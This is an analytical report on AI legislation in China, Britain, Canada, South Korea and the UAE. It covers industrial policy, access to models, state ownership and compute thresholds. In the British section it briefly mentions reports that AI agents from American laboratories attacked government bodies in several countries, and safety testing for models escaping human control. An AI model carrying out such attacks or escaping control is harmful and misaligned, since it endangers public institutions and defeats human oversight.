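Comprehensive AI legislation returned to the agenda in May 2026, when the State Council promised to speed it up, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. The legislature's own plan was less definite, asking for research and drafting, with a debate only if circumstances allowed, according to 李 (2026), in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*. On 6 November its standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and ratified an agreement to found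 a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), but it had still not passed a general AI law.

Such a law might not be strict. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says legislators should concentrate for now on removing barriers to AI development. But he would also give the rules on filing and security assessments more authority by moving them into higher-level legislation.

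#### Frontier risks

China has moved more slowly on the dangers that concern frontier safety researchers. In a July 2024 decision, the Communist Party called for a system of AI safety supervision. Around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that developers from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024. Xi later told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

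China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for the country's frontier AI governance. In September 2025 a standards committee linked to the CAC published a revised safety framework that discusses loss of control and knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. None of these steps legally requires developers to test models for such dangers. China has only soft law on these risks, while California, New York and the EU have binding rules.

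### Hosting companies that cannot leave

DeepSeek would find it very hard to threaten to leave China. Officials in its home province reportedly screen investors before they can meet its managers, and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The Carnegie Endowment adds that some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Smaller companies have had more freedom. Manus, whose AI agent ran on other developers' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

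China softened its rules in 2023 without fearing that its developers would leave, so a country can favour its developers even when that threat is absent. Officials wanted the companies to succeed for the country's sake, and the weak economy and rivalry with the United States made this more urgent. Baidu and the e-commerce companies lobbied in private, while scholars could make similar arguments in print without appearing to serve a company.

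China's strict political rules probably have little to do with hosting AI developers, so they aren't good evidence that hosting tightens regulation. The government would control what chatbots tell its citizens even if every chatbot were foreign. In early 2023, it told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Keeping foreign chatbots out also protects Chinese developers from their strongest competitors, so in this case political control and the promotion of domestic companies support each other.

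China's record also weakens the argument that countries with AI developers regulate more strictly because they can act before a model's release. That power does little for safety if the government is mainly worried about other things. Few governments have more power over a laboratory than China's has over DeepSeek, and it has used that power to guard secrets and control content. It has not required tests for severe harm, and it has explicitly exempted models that a company uses only internally.

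That could change quickly if the leadership came to see loss of control over AI or biological weapons as a threat to its own stability. The CAC already has a registry, an assessment procedure and inspectors, so it could add a test for dangerous capabilities without a new regulator. The party's leaders could make such a test permanent on their own, whereas an American president would probably need Congress. Chinese developers would have no court or election through which to resist the decision.

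## Why have Britain and Canada held back from binding rules on developers?

The British government has spent three years studying the severe risks that Chinese law mostly leaves out, yet no British law requires a developer to test for them. Canada's government proposed a bill with binding duties for developers, but it lapsed in January 2025. Neither country has a powerful AI industry of its own to protect, since Britain's leading laboratory belongs to Google and Canada's main developer, Cohere, builds models much less advanced than the leading ones.

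Both countries were involved early in AI diplomacy. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, in 2020, and Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yet neither has binding rules on developers, which suggests that concern about AI is not enough to produce them.

### Britain's postponed bill

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain set up a body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to do the testing.

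The agreement had no legal force, and developers were slow to honour it. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given the institute anything close to early access. The following month, a committee of MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access, according to Wired-Gov. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that a Lords committee criticised ministers for a "narrow view of AI safety" and warned that Britain could come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

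Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Ministers postponed it in early 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, and The Guardian reported that they wanted to stay in line with his administration. Kyle then planned a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

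### What the institute can do

AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models in "voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan's answer to a parliamentary question. Its staff examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might escape human control. They share their findings with the developer and Britain's security agencies, but they cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or order the developer to fix it.

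MPs pressed Narayan, who is responsible for AI policy, on this at a July 2026 hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate, but agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the models' release and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

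The point about China is weaker than it sounds, because the strongest models are American and run on their developers' own servers. If a government could hold those models back, hospitals and banks could have some months to repair their defences before an equally capable model became freely available.

### Why ministers say they won't legislate

Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. There were also reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

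At the Labour Party's conference, he sounded less open to a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

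John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that it concerns only models trained in Britain. Breese's article also describes the picture agency Getty Images's lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British copyright law may discourage companies from training models in the country, but it does not make a model trained in California safer.

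Narayan's second reason is that laws achieve little if the state cannot enforce them. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws against child labour in mills failed until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but also wanted to build expertise and defences. The same day he announced plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents, as well as an extension of a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. The programme had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in two pilots.

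The history supports his critics at least as well as it supports him. An act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors the authority to enter mills and punish owners who broke the rules. AISI has far more staff than the four original inspectors, but it has no right to enter developers' premises.

#### The fear of losing access

At the July hearing, Narayan had given a more serious reason. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a law to get access to models before release. Britain was the only other country that could test the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, and it had won this access through the institute's expertise. He called this a "very tenuous ability" and said that any change of system had to be judged by whether it would preserve that access.

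In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making tests before release a legal duty. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials worried more narrowly that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

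Britain could therefore lose access to a developer's product, or it could keep the product but lose any cooperation with AISI that the law didn't require. The second seems much more likely, because the developer would lose sales by withholding its product from British customers but almost nothing by ending the extra cooperation.

How much ministers should worry that a law would end useful testing depends on what the voluntary tests are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voluntary tests are worth 5 units a year to Britain and compulsory tests would be worth 6. If the probability that a law would end all useful testing is $p$, the law is worth $6(1-p)$, which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is below one in six. If the voluntary tests are worth only 2 because nobody has to act on the results, the law is better whenever $p$ is below two in three. Ministers who regard the present arrangement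 as a success therefore have good reason to protect it, much more than MPs who think it leaves the important decisions to the companies.

### The case for a law

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out the opposing view in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident, and it does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require independent checks of safety claims or halt a release. They also wanted developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm.

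The committee accepts that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the legal power, since the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both bind developers based elsewhere. Whether the companies would accept British terms depends on Britain's leverage, and its market is smaller than the EU's.

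Reynolds's argument also applies to only some of the ten gaps. A developer could plausibly resent a power to stop its next release. But OpenAI seems much less likely to abandon British customers because it had to send Britain the incident reports it already owes California, or because British law protected whistleblowers in its London office. If access were the only concern, ministers could already have passed these lighter duties.

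Narayan told the UK Parliament in October that he was considering how a cybersecurity bill could cover AI incidents and near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are due to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Opponents thought the amendment did far more than that. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith also warns, citing GovAI's figures, that regulation already delays British access to AI,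 but data protection law caused most of those delays.

The amendment is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said seven weeks later. If the government were convinced that taking legal powers over developers would mean losing access to the models, it would not have asked for those powers. Perhaps ministers think a power they may never use is safer than a duty that applies from the first day, or perhaps they disagree with one another.

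### DeepMind, investment or dependence?

The wish to protect Google DeepMind is the weakest explanation for Britain's delay. At the July hearing Narayan said that none of the three developers was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". That is not quite accurate, because DeepMind has a British-registered company and a large London laboratory, but a minister trying to keep a national champion is unlikely to have described it that way. If the government had held back to protect DeepMind, it should have become more willing to legislate after Google moved authority to California, and Reynolds's statement suggests that it did not.

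Having DeepMind in London may have helped the voluntary system at the start, when the company gave access that others did not. But its presence there did not guarantee good behaviour later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests.

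Hopes of American investment explain more of Britain's reluctance, especially in 2025. Ministers postponed the bill within weeks of Trump's inauguration. In September 2025 American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. Narayan told MPs that the government's "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning permission, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money. American companies are among the zones' main beneficiaries. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning.

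But investment explains the later evidence less well. When Narayan and Reynolds explained their reluctance in 2026, they talked mainly about access to models. Their words are not conclusive, because a minister might rather cite national security than say he is seeking investment from Microsoft. Still, events support the concern about access. The American export order of June 2026 cut off access to two Anthropic models, and Byrne said at the July hearing that the United States had delayed British access. In October Narayan reported weeks of work with the developers and the American government to "retain access" for AISI.

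Those negotiations explain Reynolds's case but also weaken it, because Britain's access to American models was in danger even though it had passed no frontier AI law. Holding back from legislation may keep developers and the US government friendly, but it cannot guarantee access if an American president decides to keep the models in the United States.

Dependence on American models cannot be the full explanation either, since Britain already depended on them when Labour promised binding rules in 2024. The government in Washington then changed, and later the models became much more valuable for finding and repairing software flaws. Britain probably postponed the rules in 2025 because it wanted American money and goodwill, while its refusal in 2026 was probably due to its dependence on American models.

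### Canada's failed act

Canada came closer to legislating. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess the risks of harm and bias, reduce them, check that its measures worked and publish a plain-language description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered the company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines could have reached C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, and C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences.

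The bill did not define "high-impact", leaving that to later regulations. It also did not mention general-purpose models, because the government wrote it before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, such as those for hiring, health care and policing. The amendments also set out separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems, including assessing risks and testing safeguards before release. That same month, France was trying to keep binding rules on foundation models out of EU law.

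Both civil society groups and technology companies criticised the act. Civil society groups objected that the government had introduced it with hardly any consultation. The new AI commissioner would sit inside the industry ministry, which was responsible for promoting the companies the commissioner would supervise. The act also exempted government institutions, and its definition of harm covered individuals but not communities. Dozens of organisations asked the government to withdraw it, and First Nations leaders complained that nobody had consulted them. Executives from Amazon and Microsoft told MPs that the bill was too vague and did not properly separate risky systems from harmless ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers on AI risk, urged Parliament to act quickly.

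Bill C-27 was still in a parliamentary committee, stuck on its privacy provisions, when Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign as prime minister. Parliament's session ended that day, and unfinished bills lapsed with it. The immediate cause of the bill's failure therefore had little to do with AI. A less contested bill might have passed before then, but opposition from both industry and people who wanted stronger protection delayed this one.

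#### Policy since 2025

Mark Carney's new government chose not to revive the act. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He also said that Canada would have to build its rules in steps because the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. In the meantime, Canada has relied on a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, introduced in September 2023, and an AI safety institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute does research and testing but has no regulatory powers. As of July 2026, Canada still had no binding requirements that applied to general-purpose models before their release.

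American pressure may have contributed. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The tax had nothing to do with safety, but a minister considering a law that mainly burdened OpenAI and Google could have expected similar pressure.

### Did Cohere shape the rules?

Canada's support for Cohere seems similar to the French government's support for Mistral. In December 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power. In August 2025 it signed an agreement to explore using the company's models in the public service, and in October 2026 it committed to buying a stake in the company. Owning part of Cohere would give the government a financial reason not to burden it with strict rules.

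The timing does not suggest that Cohere caused the act to fail. Cohere was already three years old when the government introduced the bill, and was one of the country's most prominent start-ups when Champagne extended it to general-purpose systems. Canada tightened its proposal while it had a promising developer, whereas France abandoned its own once Mistral existed. By the time the first large subsidy came, a month before Parliament's session ended, the bill had been stuck for months.

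Cohere did not seem to oppose all rules. It was among the first companies to sign the voluntary code, which Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, rejected, saying Canada needed more "builders" rather than referees. But Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said in 2023 that doomsday scenarios distracted from more immediate dangers. That view would favour rules on particular uses over duties for frontier models.

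Cohere may matter more to the decisions made since 2025. Solomon has treated Canadian AI companies mainly as an economic asset, and Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha gives it a second base in Berlin, so Canada has more reason to accommodate the company. But protecting Cohere cannot explain why Canada has no law that applies only to frontier developers, because a threshold of 10^26 training operations would have exempted Cohere while covering the large American developers.

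### Restraint without a champion

Britain and Canada held back from binding rules almost as firmly as France did in 2023, even though foreigners would have borne most of the cost. Britain did so with no developer of its own to protect. If governments relaxed rules only to protect their own companies, both countries should have been among the strictest. Dependence on foreign developers can evidently restrain a government as much as the wish to protect domestic ones.

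The EU has binding rules even though it also relies on American models. But it has about 450 million people, compared with Britain's 69 million and Canada's 41 million, so a developer would lose much more by leaving. It also agreed on its rules in December 2023, before Trump's second term made it riskier to antagonize the US government. Britain had not yet introduced a bill when he took office, and Canada's had lapsed two weeks earlier.

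American legislation could remove much of the risk that Reynolds described. If Congress passed one of the bills now before it and required tests before release, a British law asking for the same tests would require little extra work from developers and give the White House few grounds to complain. Access to the models would then no longer be a good reason for ministers to refuse.

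## What happens where the state backs or owns the developers, as in South Korea and the UAE?

A country can pay for its own AI models to try to escape the dependence that worries British ministers. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates both do this, but they regulate AI very differently. South Korea has had a binding AI law since January 2026, while the UAE has no general AI law and relies mostly on strategies and guidance.

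In practice, South Korea and the UAE treat their own developers more alike than this suggests. The Korean statute requires developers to manage severe risks, but only for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), no Korean model had reached that level by early 2026.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. The government pledged about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) and gives the teams computing power and data. It wants their models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and it eliminates teams at regular evaluations. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI for its low score and Naver Cloud because part of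 its model came from Alibaba.

Park reports that Naver and its rival Kakao, which had failed to win a place in the contest, welcomed the new AI law's support for the industry but worried about the duties it imposed. Smaller companies complained more. In a late 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up network, 98% of AI start-ups had no practical plan for complying.

### What the Korean act requires

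The statute, which English-language sources call the AI Basic Act or the AI Framework Act, both promotes and regulates AI. Its first article promises to protect human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness", in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents (2026) lists 17 articles on developing the technology and industry and 10 on ethics and trust. Amendments had added three of the 17 by the time the act took effect.

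Article 32 requires developers of the most capable models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the act, adds to the compute threshold the conditions that a system use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would require developers to report serious incidents within seven days and major changes to the system within a month.

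The act does not specify which dangerous capabilities developers must test for. That is probably why Schwab and colleagues conclude that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires developers to conduct evaluations.

Other, broader duties require companies to tell users when a product runs on generative AI, label its output, and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. This rule affects OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

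The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the ministry can impose it for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an official order. A developer that ignored Article 32 would therefore be fined only if it also ignored an order to comply. The orders are a stronger sanction than the fine because the ministry can suspend a service, which would cost OpenAI or Google far more than $20,000.

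The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The grace period therefore runs until at least January 2027. Officials have said they may extend it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

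### Why promotion and regulation share one law

The ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry. Park, a law professor in Seoul who followed the process closely, says officials informally suggested that they had to include regulation to win over citizen groups and progressive legislators. An earlier bill had contained the principle "allow first, regulate later", which citizen groups attacked and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting in 2023. That bill lapsed the following year. The next National Assembly merged 19 bills into one, removed the principle and passed the result on 26 December 2024. Both main parties supported it despite the political crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law.

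Park also accuses the ministry of seeking power. Its AI division grew out of the telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority to internet platforms, and a law covering AI in every industry gave it an advantage over other ministries. Park has a side in this dispute, since he advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later helped draft proposals to amend the act. He concedes that the Korean public tends to blame the government after accidents, which gave officials a more respectable reason to act quickly. His account of the bargain is more believable than his account of the ministry's motive, because the earlier bill failed without the bargain.

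The Korean government wanted to promote its developers, but the people whose support it needed wanted safeguards in return, so its effort led to more regulation on paper.

#### A narrower law in practice

The ministry then took back part of what it had conceded by using the decree and its guidelines to exempt most businesses that merely use AI. Suppose a hospital uses a hiring system bought from a software company. EU law requires both the hospital and the software company to protect the job applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the hospital is a "user" whom the software company must protect, and the applicant has almost no protection. The guidelines also limit many high-impact categories to fully automated systems. The ministry said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualified.

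It changed the rules for the most capable models much less, which Park attributes to the small number of developers they cover. Because all of those developers were foreign, the difference looks like protection of national champions, but most of the businesses that gained from the exemptions were employers, banks and hospitals rather than AI developers. American companies had lobbied too, and Park writes that Seoul considered their views carefully because of its alliance and trade with the United States.

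The result pleased few people. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), the privacy lawyer Min called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that citizen groups described the regulation as "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would hurt competitiveness. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, objects to broad definitions and too much paperwork. Min is right about the fines, but the government could have weakened the law further. It refused to suspend the regulatory provisions (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*), and a bill to delay them for three years failed.

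#### Amendments during 2026

Changes to the law in its first year have mostly helped the industry. Since July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년*, 2026). An amendment passed by October requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a central platform (Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, 2026).

Legislators have also proposed stricter rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills between late June and early August. One, introduced by a conservative legislator, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another, from the governing Democratic Party, would make companies limit in advance what an AI agent may do. Other bills would relax the labelling duties.

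South Korean legislators introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. In November, the presidential council on AI strategy decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for misuse of AI that threatens lives or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, critics were still complaining that nobody knew which companies had which duties, or how victims could get compensation when an AI agent causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

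### The UAE as owner

In the UAE, the state owns or controls the main developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. G42 develops AI and builds data centres, and its shareholders include the state investment fund Mubadala and Microsoft. G42 and Mubadala also founded MGX, an investment company with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The UAE therefore owns part of some frontier developers that it cannot regulate as their home state.

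Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. Since 2024 he has also chaired the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy, and G42's chief executive is a member.

The UAE's federal government published an AI strategy in 2017 and a charter of principles in 2024, but neither creates enforceable duties. Binding rules exist in narrower areas. In 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial laws and courts, added rules on AI to its data protection regime. A company there must tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data, and it has further duties for high-risk uses, including appointing an officer to oversee the system. These rules apply to companies linked to the zone, whereas the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 are based in Abu Dhabi. The rules also address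 personal data, not the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon.

In June 2026 the UAE announced a federal authority for AI and data that reports directly to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). It combines the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator and the Emirates Data Office, which the government had created to oversee a 2021 personal data law. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* (2026) reports that the authority must also increase AI's contribution to GDP, so the officials who protect people's data now work for an organisation with a growth target. The authority can also propose legislation, according to Hit 96.7's *Dubai launches federal body for AI and data* (2026), so any future AI law may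 well come from it.

### Conditions on American chips

The strictest requirements on G42 probably come from the US government. Since 2023 exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, because US officials feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and the two companies gave both governments security assurances. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, if it met security and reporting requirements.

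G42 has a strong reason to comply with the conditions of the US chip licences, since it has no equally good supplier. But those conditions protect American interests by restricting who may use the chips and requiring the company to guard against theft and diversion. Although guarding against theft has some safety value, the conditions do not require the Technology Innovation Institute to test whether the next Falcon model is dangerous. The US government could add that requirement, though people in the UAE would have no say in the decision.

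### Capture when the state is on both sides

Regulatory capture usually involves lobbying, but companies don't need to lobby when their chair also chairs the council that makes policy for them.

State ownership alone should not make a government more lenient if it cares equally about everyone in the country. The rule from earlier sections prevents harm worth 6 and costs developers 4, so the country gains 2 whether the developer is private or public. But the cost to the government's own budget depends on ownership. If the government taxes profits at 20%, the rule costs it 0.8, but if it owns the whole company, the rule costs it 4. A government that weighs only the cost to its budget against half of the harm to the public, or 3, would adopt the rule for a private company and reject it for its own. State ownership is therefore most dangerous where nothing forces the government to count harm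 to the public in full.

Evidence from other industries supports this worry. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. In many of those cases, one level of government was regulating another. The conflict of interest should be worse where the owner and the regulator are the same people.

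A state that owns a developer can also impose safety measures without passing a law. Abu Dhabi's government could instruct the Technology Innovation Institute to test every model before release, faster than a legislature could pass a law requiring it. But unless the institute had to publish the results, outsiders could not tell whether it had complied.

South Korea has a milder version of the problem. The ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act also runs the contest to develop a national model. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously led LG AI Research, one of the contestants, and Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the presidential council, led AI research at Naver. Such ties do not guarantee favours, since Naver lost its place in the contest while Ha was the president's adviser on AI. The conflict will be harder to manage if the programme succeeds, because a Korean model at the frontier could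 fall under Article 32, and the ministry might then have to suspend a model it had paid for and promised to the public.

### Why only South Korea legislated

| | South Korea | UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State's role | Funds competing private teams | Owns or controls the main developers |
| General AI law | In force since January 2026 | None |
| Main AI authority | Ministry that also funds the models | Federal authority that also promotes AI's economic contribution |
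| Who can press for stricter rules | Voters, legislators, citizen groups, human rights commission | Mainly the rulers themselves and the US government |

Elections and civil society probably explain most of the difference. Korean legislators wanted credit for an early AI law, and citizen groups were strong enough to help block a bill they considered too lenient. The UAE's Federal National Council is mostly advisory, a limited electorate chooses only half of its members, and the country has no political parties. The German research institute GIGA (2025) argues that citizens in countries such as China and the UAE accept state-led AI more readily because of how their governments present technological progress, which weakens civil society further.

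Legal tradition explains less. Both countries have mainly codified law, and the UAE's 2021 data law shows that it is willing to legislate on technology. But the UAE's rulers can issue a law by decree whenever they need one, so they lose little by waiting. The Korean ministry spent more than four years getting its act passed and had reason to take the opportunity when it came.

The UAE's reliance on foreign investment gives it another reason to regulate lightly, and GIGA counts it among the countries that attract companies and talent with flexible rules. But investors do not always want fewer laws. Dubai's financial centre attracts foreign banks partly by offering detailed, binding rules and independent courts. South Korea also depends on American technology, which seems to have affected the content of its AI law more than the decision to pass one.

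China complicates the political explanation because it has binding rules on generative AI but no competitive elections or strong civil society. Its government had to control what many private companies' chatbots told the public. The UAE's rulers have less need for a law to do this because they own the main developers and can give them instructions.

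## Are legal thresholds drawn to spare domestic firms?

South Korea's threshold of 10^26 training operations exempted every Korean developer from the AI Basic Act's duties on severe risks when the act took effect. A government could use such a threshold to pass a law that looks strict but places no burden on its own developers. It could also choose that number to match another country's threshold or to cover only the most dangerous models. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where each country's models fall relative to the threshold and what officials wrote when they chose it.

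### Estimating training compute

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives

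$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it takes 3.6 × 10^25. The EU's strictest rules for models would apply, but the model would still be well below the threshold of 10^26 in South Korea and California. Reaching that threshold with the same data would take about 1.1 trillion parameters.

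Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Mistral Large 3, which the French developer released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses about 41 billion at a time. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the model's training data. If Mistral used 15 trillion tokens, training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold. Counting all 675 billion parameters would wrongly give 6.1 × 10^25, far above it. California's law also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, but the formula leaves out most of it.

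### The rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The developer must notify the Commission but can try to rebut the presumption. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers*, the developer can argue either that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the first argument is an obvious one for a developer well behind the frontier.

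The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as test results and how many people and businesses use the model. A European developer therefore can't be sure of avoiding the stricter duties by staying just under the threshold.

*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen, 2026) explains that a model must meet all three of South Korea's conditions: at least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology, and potentially widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights. Schwab and colleagues say South Korea can also designate models, but this power apparently cannot be used on a model below 10^26 operations, because all three conditions must be met.

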